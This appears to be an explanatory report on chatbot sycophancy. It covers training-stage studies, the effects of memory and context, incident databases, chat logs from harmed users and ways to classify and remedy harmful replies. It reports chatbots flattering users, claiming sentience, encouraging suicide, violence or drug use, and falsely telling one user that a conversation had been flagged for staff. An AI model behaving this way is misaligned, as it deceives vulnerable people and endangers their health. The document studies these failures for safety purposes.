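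Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that isolates one cause, the values that training rewards. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model to judge the replies. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, the judge rewarded one copy for expressing the value and another for expressing its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the copies trained towards the values and 36.93% in those trained against them. For every value, the copy trained towards it had the higher rate, and the average gap grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points at step 1,000.

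The researchers chose these 20 values expecting them to encourage sycophancy. Of 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. However, the request that another language model used to write the judges' instructions didn't mention sycophancy, and its instructions for "social harmony" still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

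### Which stage of training is responsible?

The usual explanation for sycophancy has been preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people, and the scoring models that stand in for them, often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. Training on these preferences would be expected to produce more such replies, but the preferences alone don't show how sycophantic a model already was before this training.

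In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies on three measures. "Pushback" is how often a model abandoned a correct answer under a series of objections. "Opinion" is how often it took the user's side on a contested question with two options, where 50% would be neutral. "Social" is an average of several *ELEPHANT* measures.

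| Measure | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
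| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. In every row, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Social sycophancy rose most between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, by 27 to 35 points.

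The 92% figure sometimes understates the importance of preference training because it includes the base model's own score. Tülu 3's opinion sycophancy score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest rise in opinion sycophancy, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. This is surprising because these rewards have no obvious connection with pleasing the user.

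Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. As in the work on the Assistant Axis, they found a direction in each model's activations, here by subtracting the average activations for answers that disagreed with the user from those for answers that agreed. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated that direction. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning contributes to sycophancy, though a high score doesn't prove that a dataset taught the behaviour.

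A more serious problem with blaming supervised fine-tuning is that leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example replies that these open models imitated. The open models may therefore have copied sycophancy that preference training had produced in the commercial models. The researchers can't check this because the commercial models' detailed training recipes aren't public.

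Yao and colleagues found that the two behaviours they tested had different origins. Agreement with a claim in the question was already present in every base model. Base models also gave more weight to some sources than to others, and later training mostly preserved this order. The study made ten comparisons between sources, such as a professor against a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across models and sets of questions, the same source's suggestion had more effect in both the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases.

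The tendency to change an answer after an objection that gives no reason seemed to come from later training. The three base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers. All the versions with further training changed their answers more often than their base models did, including those that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

The two studies appear to contradict each other on pushback, but they tested it very differently. The base models tested by Yang and colleagues abandoned well over half of their correct answers, but they faced up to four increasingly forceful objections, with reasons and citations, and replied in free text. Yao and colleagues used a single objection that gave no reason, and counted only single-letter replies. A model that resists a bare "Are you sure?" may still yield to the fourth argument. Base models are also hard to test in conversation. Yang and colleagues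 had to filter out malformed replies, and Yao and colleagues had to exclude a fourth base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

The two studies agree where the comparison between them is fairer. Both found that preference training made Tülu 3 8B give way less often than it had after supervised fine-tuning. Both also found that OLMo models gave way more often at each stage after supervised fine-tuning, although they tested different generations of OLMo. The effect of preference training therefore depends on how a developer does it.

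Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three collections of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless because the claims deserved agreement. For wrong claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on Chatbot Arena would therefore reward agreement with such claims, while training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it. The study didn't train models on these collections, so it doesn't show how much of the difference would reach users.

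The four studies are therefore mostly compatible. Sharma and colleagues showed that preferences can reward sycophancy, and the later work shows that models can acquire much of it before preference training begins, so no single stage explains all of it. The open models in these studies are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they learned from ready-made comparisons, whereas the GPT-4o update used ratings from live users. Preference training could have a considerably larger effect in a product like ChatGPT.

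### User context and memory

A model can express a disposition fixed in training very differently with different users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 US college students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over about two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

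| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

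Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy rate rose from 30% to about 75% when researchers gave it a memory profile. The profile had a larger effect than the history it summarised despite being far shorter, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. The instruction to personalise the reply, which the researchers included with the profile, may be part of the reason. GPT 5.1's results suggest that a chatbot can receive personal information without becoming more sycophantic.

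These findings make it harder to separate a disposition from drift. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every day, and the product gradually builds a profile of them. Sycophantic replies become more common over the weeks, which looks like drift. But if the product loads the same profile into a new chat, the rate will be high from the first reply. Training determined how the model responds to the personal information that the conversations supplied. Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be better understood as dependent on the interaction than as a fixed property of a model.

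Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the length and content of the context separately, using their 14 models and invented users. The table shows how inappropriate agreement changed compared with sending the same message on its own.

| What came before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| 32,000 tokens that included personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
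| User's profile, then 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| User's profile, then 32,000 tokens of that user's conversation | +3.53 points |
| User's profile alone | +6.97 points |

Length by itself slightly reduced sycophancy, while personal content increased it. The user's profile had the most effect when it came directly before the message, so a long conversation can weaken a trigger as well as build one up. Another user's profile made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

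Jain and colleagues also found that long conversations unrelated to the user raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Length may therefore matter for some models. The Llama result is doubtful, though, because the researchers had to discard the 55% of these conversations that made the model produce nonsense.

Memory carries over into new chats, so a tester who messages Gemini 2.5 Pro from an empty account might measure less than half the rate of sycophancy that a long-term user would get. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

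### Statistical tendency, character and intent

A disposition, as defined here, does not require an aim, just as a loaded die can favor six without having one. One objection to the word is that it turns a statistical pattern into a character trait, and some descriptions of sycophancy do invite this reading. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a definition in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval", which sounds like a person with an aim.

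The objection is right that sycophancy isn't a single trait. A model can resist pushback on facts and still flatter both sides of a quarrel, and the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues measured seem to have different origins. Calling a chatbot "sycophantic" is therefore too vague, and a more useful description would name the trigger, the kind of reply and the rate. For example, in 45% of cases, ChatGPT-5.3 on its website told both people in a conflict that they weren't at fault.

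In at least two of the models, the sycophancy direction affects how much the model flatters the user, rather than only correlating with it. When Yang and colleagues added this direction to the models' activations, SmolLM3's average sycophancy score on 20 new prompts rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, and Tülu 3's rose from 21.5 to 41.8. OLMo 3's barely changed.

A second objection is that "disposition" implies that the company intended the behaviour. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues) describes human flattery as intentional and self-interested, but AI sycophancy as a by-product of how training rewards models. Developers can produce it without meaning to, as the judges' instructions for "social harmony" show. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and its account describes a failure to measure the behaviour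 and act on testers' doubts rather than a plan to flatter users.

That account comes from the company itself, and the absence of a plan in one case doesn't rule out a commercial motive in others. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models keep people engaged, while users bear most of the risk. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that would bear on intent, such as whether a company has compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect user growth or paid subscriptions, and whether it released an update despite known risks to retain paying users. A company's internal records could answer those questions, but tests of its chatbot could not, because the same failure rate could result from a deliberate choice or an oversight.

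## What do incident reports show, and how could a single incident be classified?

Tests can show how a chatbot tends to behave, but an incident happens once, to one person, and the public usually learns of it from a news article or a lawsuit. Databases collect these accounts, and a few researchers have obtained the conversations themselves. Both kinds of evidence establish that chatbots have been involved in serious harm. Neither yet includes how often the harmful reply recurs when someone replays the conversation, the measurement that would best distinguish a random failure from drift or a disposition.

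### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database is a community-driven archive of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. It held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Nearly every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date, the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries into its own categories.

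Many of the categories describe harm. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a scheme that separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Two other schemes deal with cause:

- **Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** links what a system was for, the technology it used and the technical reason it failed. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".
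- **MIT's causal taxonomy** covers who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it arose.

Neither scheme has a field for random, drifting or dispositional failure. In MIT's taxonomy, all three would probably get the same labels, because in each case an AI system caused unintended harm after its release. GMF's list of failure causes includes "concept drift", but this term describes data in use becoming different from the training data, and is unrelated to the length of a conversation. The closest thing to a failure rate is in CSET's proposed incident reporting form, which, according to Sidhu and colleagues, includes frequency among its measures of impact.

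Even the existing cause fields are often empty. Krawczyk and colleagues found that annotators fill in the optional taxonomies inconsistently, and Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Where a cause does appear, it may be very general. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, for which the cause listed under GMF was "distributional bias". A reader can't tell from that label whether, for instance, the instructions given to human raters had skewed the training.

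One entry in the AI Incident Database contains good evidence of cause in its text, but a researcher searching by category could not find it. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) describes an experiment in which a therapy chatbot, trained to please its users, told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine. It gave this advice only when its stored memory indicated that the user depended on its guidance, which makes this a disposition with a known trigger.

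The databases also define a single incident differently. The OECD's monitor lists a worldwide tendency of several companies' chatbots as one incident, *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks*, based on news coverage of studies from MIT and Stanford. The entry includes an AI-generated note explaining this decision and fields for the type of harm, the people affected and the system's task, but no field for cause. The AI Incident Database allows similar events involving the same system to be recorded as "variants". If one disposition harmed fifty people, these conventions could produce one entry, one entry with 49 variants, or fifty entries. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same problem for harm that one model causes through many separate products. The number of incidents therefore can't be read as the number of distinct faults.

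### What 1,331 incidents involving children can show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to classify incidents by cause. It assigns a single primary "failure mode" to each of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including chatbots, tools that make fake nude images, and a school's weapons detector.

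| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Largest failure mode in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment failures | 779 | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse and abuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour and technical failures | 196 | General lack of robustness or reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Privacy or confidentiality leakage |

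Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models alone can't anticipate most of the documented harm. That seems right for fake images, where the harmed child may never have used the system. But more than 15% of chatbot incidents may still come from the model, because several of the deployment codes could cover a learned disposition. For example, Snapchat's My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the researchers coded as a violation of contextual norms. If My AI gave such replies consistently, training may have produced them, and the decision to offer the chatbot to children would be a second cause.

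Another of their examples is a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. Its primary code is "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which they gave to 146 incidents in all. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. The code applies equally well whether the chatbot's replies worsened over the months or it behaved the same way from the first day.

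In a random sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement on failure modes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jiao and colleagues therefore call all their findings about failure modes provisional. They also warn that how often something appears in their collection doesn't show how often it happens in the world. News coverage favours sudden, visible and legally actionable events, while dependence on a chatbot builds up privately and may never produce anything to report. A single product can also account for many incidents.

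### The missing denominator

A database counts conversations that went wrong and leaves out the ones that didn't. To get from reports to a failure rate, an investigator would need two further numbers:

reports = replies × failure rate × share of harmful replies that someone reports

Two chatbots can have the same number of reported incidents even if one's failure rate is a thousand times higher. Suppose the first sends a billion replies to people in distress and one in a million is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful replies, and if people report 1% of them, the database receives ten reports. The second sends ten million such replies and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful replies, and if people report 0.1% of them, the database also receives ten reports.

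By October 2025, researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases of people who fell into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). That month, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users that Santa Clara University mentions in its account of the estimate. Dividing the 17 cases by this number would not give a meaningful rate, because the first figure depends on which cases reached the press and the second counts people who showed possible signs of illness, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect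 well on them.

Selective reporting probably affects the three classes of failure differently. A user who gets one bad answer in a short chat may simply ask again, so random failures are likely to be under-reported. A three-week conversation that ends with the user in hospital is much more newsworthy, so harm would look concentrated in long conversations even if the failure rate per reply never rose. Once journalists have a name for a pattern, such as "AI psychosis", they will look for more cases that fit it. The reports can still be true, and several similar ones from unconnected users are some evidence of a disposition, because random failures would be unlikely to resemble one another so closely.

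### Chat logs from 19 harmed users

The best direct evidence comes from chat logs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 81% of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, though the researchers couldn't estimate the model for nine of the participants.

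The researchers wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message, with the three previous messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's coding matched that of the majority of human coders 78% of the time.

The paper's text reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, while its chart caption says more than 70%. Both figures need careful interpretation because one of the six markers is summarising what the user has just said, which a good counsellor might also do. That marker appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. A more worrying marker, attributing grand or historic significance to the user or the conversation, appeared in 37.5%. Chatbots also implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

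These behaviours are far too common to be random failures, though they may not have been harmful in every case. The logs are not enough to determine where the behaviours came from, because users and chatbots had been influencing each other for thousands of messages.

The replies to people in crisis were much more varied. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. They then looked at what the chatbot did within the next three messages.

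| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases according to its introduction and chart, but in 17% according to its results section. The lower number may be a slip, since it is also the share of cases in which they discouraged violence.

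The 9.9% corresponds to about seven of the 69 suicidal messages. If the messages were independent, the underlying rate could be between about 5% and 20%. Several may come from the same user, which would widen that range. The bigger problem for classification is that each message got only one reply, so, as with chatbots A and B earlier, we can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot fails occasionally in every context or always in a few.

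Moore and colleagues also estimated how many messages remained after each point in a conversation, adjusting for how far through the conversation that point was. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. The researchers suggest safeguards on such topics may degrade over many turns, but they also say these messages could either promote heavy use or result from it. People who enjoy romantic role-play may talk for longer, so the result isn't evidence of drift.

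Another result fits a disposition better. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. A trigger would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the two were already in a romantic role-play and the user's latest message was only one part of a long romantic exchange.

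How the researchers found participants limits all of these figures. Volunteers either answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them or came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers then excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it cannot show whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter everyone else. If they flatter everyone equally, sycophancy might still contribute to delusions in vulnerable people, but finding it in a person's log would do little to explain why that person came to harm.

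The accuracy of the coding also varied widely. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, agreement between Gemini and the human coders was only 0.08, where 0 is what would be expected by chance.

### The case of Allan Brooks

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, is one of the best documented. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, he had a 21-day conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025 that ran to more than a million words and convinced him he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. ChatGPT also told him, repeatedly and falsely, that it had flagged the conversation for OpenAI staff to review.

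Adler obtained the transcript and published an analysis that October, using automated classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism.

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount that Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. Each reassurance stayed in the context and could make the next one more likely, so one unlucky reply early on might have started the run. The transcript does rule out fifty independent accidents, because a mostly safe system would be extremely unlikely to produce that many by chance.

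Adler told Nolan that such delusions are common and patterned enough that "I definitely don’t think they’re a glitch". Recurrence across users is the right kind of evidence for a disposition, but this evidence comes from reported cases, which may not be representative. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to distress. If the newer version behaves better in the same situations, that would suggest the earlier behaviour depended on training or on the product's controls. OpenAI's notorious GPT-4o update can't fully explain the earlier behaviour, because the company had withdrawn it by the end of April.

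### Replaying one conversation

Suppose investigators have everything they need to study a single incident. The case and all its numbers are invented. A user believes a prescribed drug is suppressing their special gift. At turn 180, the user asks whether to stop taking it, and the chatbot says yes.

The investigators first give the full history back to the same model version and sample 200 new replies to the message at turn 180. They leave the original reply out of the count, because they chose this conversation for having gone wrong. Then they change one thing at a time, drawing 200 replies for each condition:

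1. **Last message only.** They send the question in a new chat, reworded slightly so that it makes sense alone.
2. **Shortened history.** They keep only the 20 turns before the question, in which the user still mentions the gift.
3. **Other users' everyday histories.** They put the question after 179 turns of someone else's conversation about cooking or travel, using 20 such histories ten times each.
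4. **Other users' similar histories.** They do the same with 20 equally long conversations in which a different user describes a comparable belief.
5. **Earlier model version.** They give the original full history to the version that the company released before this one.

The table shows how many of the 200 replies might be harmful in four possible outcomes.

| What the model receives | Chance | Drift | Disposition | Mixed |
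|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| Last message only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Last 20 turns and the question | 0 | 5 | 38 | 17 |
| Others' everyday histories, 179 turns | 1 | 34 | 1 | 12 |
| Others' similar histories, 179 turns | 0 | 37 | 42 | 31 |
| Full history, earlier version | 0 | 33 | 3 | 20 |

In the first outcome, the harmful reply almost never returns. One harmful reply in 200 is a failure rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval extending to almost 3%. The differences between counts of 0 and 1 are not meaningful. As far as these tests can show, the user was probably unlucky. If the trigger were something the investigators never varied, such as the user's habit of writing in capitals, the full-history replay would normally still produce a high count, because it contains the capitals too. The full-history replay is therefore the most informative single test for chance.

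In the drift column, the count of harmful replies rises with the length of the conversation. It is 1 when the question is asked alone, 5 after 20 turns, and 36 after 179 turns, even when those turns are about cooking. Chance could explain the rise to 5 but not the rise to 36.

In the disposition column, conversation length makes no visible difference. Twenty turns that mention the belief produce as many harmful replies as the full history, while 179 turns about cooking produce almost none. The failure also recurs with other people who hold similar beliefs. The earlier version rarely fails on the same text, so something that changed between the versions must be responsible. Training is the most likely cause if the investigators kept the company's instructions, temperature and filters the same. If the question alone had produced 40 harmful replies, the trigger would have been in the question.

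No single factor explains the last column. Everyday conversation of the same length raises the rate from 1% to 6%, and 20 turns about the belief raise it to 8.5%. The full history raises it to 22%, more than the 13.5% that adding the two increases would give. Length and content seem to strengthen each other, although the full history also contains more talk of the belief than the 20 turns do. Reporting the whole column is more accurate than choosing one label, which would leave out part of the explanation.

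Totals can also hide a pattern. Suppose 28 of the 31 harmful replies in the mixed column's fifth row came from only three of the 20 histories. The belief alone would then not be enough to trigger the failure, and the investigators would need to compare those three conversations with the other 17. They should therefore use many histories and record the count for each.

A high count for the full history also doesn't show how the conversation reached that state. Suppose the chatbot in the disposition column first endorsed the user's belief at turn 60. The investigators replay turn 60 and find that only 3 of 200 replies endorse it. They then replace the original endorsement with a cautious reply and replay turn 180, where the count drops from 40 to 4. A random failure at turn 60 would then have made a failure at turn 180 much more likely. The test is imperfect because the user's later messages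 still respond to the endorsement that was removed. A simulated user could continue the conversation from turn 60 instead, but then the results would depend on the simulation as well as the chatbot.

Replaying the conversation classifies the chatbot's reply, but it can't show that the reply caused what the user did next. Showing that requires evidence from outside the conversation.

### What prevents replay in practice

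Ezell and colleagues list the records that investigators would need. They wrote the list for AI agents, which act through tools such as web browsers, but most of it applies to any chatbot:

- everything the model received, including the company's hidden instructions and any outside information
- its replies and any reasoning that it wrote out first
- the inputs and outputs of filters and other surrounding software
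- the exact model version, with settings such as temperature and random seeds
- a log of what changed in each new version

Rerunning the model with the original seed may reproduce the harmful reply, which would confirm that the reconstruction is accurate. Investigators need new seeds to measure the failure rate, because the original seed would ideally give the same reply every time.

Existing databases contain almost none of this, and much of it disappears quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Brooks still had the transcript when Adler's analysis appeared about five months after the conversation, but an ordinary transcript doesn't contain the hidden instructions, the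 filters' decisions or the settings.

The model involved in an incident may no longer be available to test. The faulty GPT-4o update was in use for less than a week, so anyone it harmed would have had almost no time to test it. A model may also change while keeping the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared their October 2025 tests of OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest with another project's tests from August. In August, negative behaviours such as reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as positive ones such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. An investigator who replayed an August conversation in October could have attributed the original replies to chance when the model had changed.

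Outsiders usually have to use the programming interface, which may not behave like the product the user had. Kirgis and colleagues measured the difference for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using the same 14 opening messages for each model on ChatGPT's website and through the programming interface. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand.

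GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the interface as on the website, and it referred users to outside help only one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and the website gave the worse replies, so no fixed correction could convert one set of results into the other. The sample was small (14 conversations per setting) and the human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. OpenAI's documentation described both interface models as suitable for evaluating the chat product's behaviour, so an investigator would have had good reason to rely on them.

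Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they couldn't test the effect of memory. In a real case, memory could determine the result. The therapy chatbot in the methamphetamine experiment would have passed any replay that left out its memory. Micah Carroll, a researcher on that experiment, told The Washington Post that "the vast majority of users would only see reasonable answers" from such a chatbot. Users can also carry context between chats. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many new conversations. A replay of any one of those conversations would need to include the pasted text, and still might not show how the personality first developed.

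Privacy is the hardest obstacle to comparisons with other users. The person harmed, or their family, may agree to share a log, but the fourth condition in the worked example needs intimate conversations from 20 other people who have reported nothing. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs and still decided not to release them in full.

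A company could run the replays on its own servers and share only the counts, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of histories and its grading. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access to the original model instead, on the company's premises if necessary. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI, which let government institutes in Britain and the United States test o1 before its release.

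## How does the classification change the remedy?

In the invented medication case, the replays that identified the cause also suggested a repair. If the cause was chance, generating another reply would almost always have worked. If it was drift, shortening the conversation history would have prevented most of the harmful replies. If it was a learned disposition, returning to the earlier model version would have prevented most of them.

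### Random failure

When a model nearly always replies safely, a company can reduce the remaining failures by drawing several replies and taking a vote. Suppose the software draws three replies to the same message, and each is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is harmful if exactly two are harmful, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is:

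3p² − 2p³

Taking a majority vote over three independent replies cuts a 5% failure rate to about 0.7%, but raises a 60% rate to about 65%. Voting therefore helps only where the model fails less than half the time.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Suppose the harm depends on a single choice between a safe opening and a harmful one. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A 5% chance of the harmful opening falls to 0.3%, while a 60% chance rises to 69%.

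A second model that checks each reply before the user sees it doesn't depend on what the chatbot usually does. If it blocks 90% of harmful replies, users see a tenth as many, however often the chatbot produces them.

| Original failure rate | Majority of three | Temperature halved | Checker that blocks 90% of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
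| 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 65% | 69% | 6% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 8% |

A company can't predict the effect of voting from an average failure rate. Chatbots A, B and C in the earlier example all failed 5% of the time. Voting would cut A's rate to 0.7%, because A failed 5% of the time on every prompt. It wouldn't change B's rate, because B always failed on one prompt in 20. C failed 20% of the time on a quarter of the prompts, and voting would roughly halve its overall rate, to 2.6%.

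Real chatbots vary in the same way. Cantor and colleagues asked consumer apps one very-high-risk question about suicide 100 times each. ChatGPT answered directly 25 times and Gemini 83 times. Taking the majority of three responses would lower ChatGPT's rate of direct answers to about 16% but raise Gemini's to about 92%.

Evidence that averaging works comes from exam-style tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found that it reduced variance but not bias. Averaging is harder in conversation because two replies to a distressed user rarely match, so the software has to sort them into safe and harmful before it can count votes. A company with a reliable classifier could do better than voting by discarding the harmful replies and sending a safe one. Even if each reply had a 60% chance of being harmful, all three would be harmful only 22% of the time.

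Generating three replies takes about three times as much computing as generating one, and the user can't start reading until the vote is over. Checkers raise false alarms. Suppose a chatbot sends 20 million replies a day, 20 of them harmful, and its checker catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 1% of safe ones. Each day it would stop 18 harmful replies and about 200,000 safe ones. That is tolerable if a flag only makes the chatbot generate a new reply, but not if it ends the conversation.

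Anthropic's classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and displays a banner with helplines when it detects them, so a false alarm does little harm. But the banner doesn't change the chatbot's reply, so it can't replace a check on the reply itself.

### Drift

If the failure rate rises with the length of a conversation, a company can limit the length. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from 0.1% at turn 1 to 2% at turn 80. One 80-turn conversation would contain 0.84 harmful replies on average, while four fresh 20-turn conversations would contain 0.26 in total. A learned disposition with a 5% failure rate would produce an average of four harmful replies either way if every message contained its trigger.

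A limit on conversation length has to take effect before most of the decline. In Salmani and Lewis's tests of open models under pressure, about 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a 20-turn limit would have been too late. Break reminders are weaker still, because the context stays the same if the user continues. Stored memory can also bring the same material into a new chat.

A more serious drawback of starting a new conversation is that the chatbot loses any earlier warning signs. If someone described suicidal thoughts yesterday and asks about medication doses today, the chatbot can't tell them apart from anyone else asking about doses.

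OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, address this problem. They are short factual notes, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about anything in a user's earlier conversations that matters for safety. OpenAI says that it keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and doesn't treat them as general personalisation or long-term memory. The company also trained ChatGPT to act on them, for example by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting safer alternatives. Mental-health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much of the history is relevant and how long the model should consider it. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

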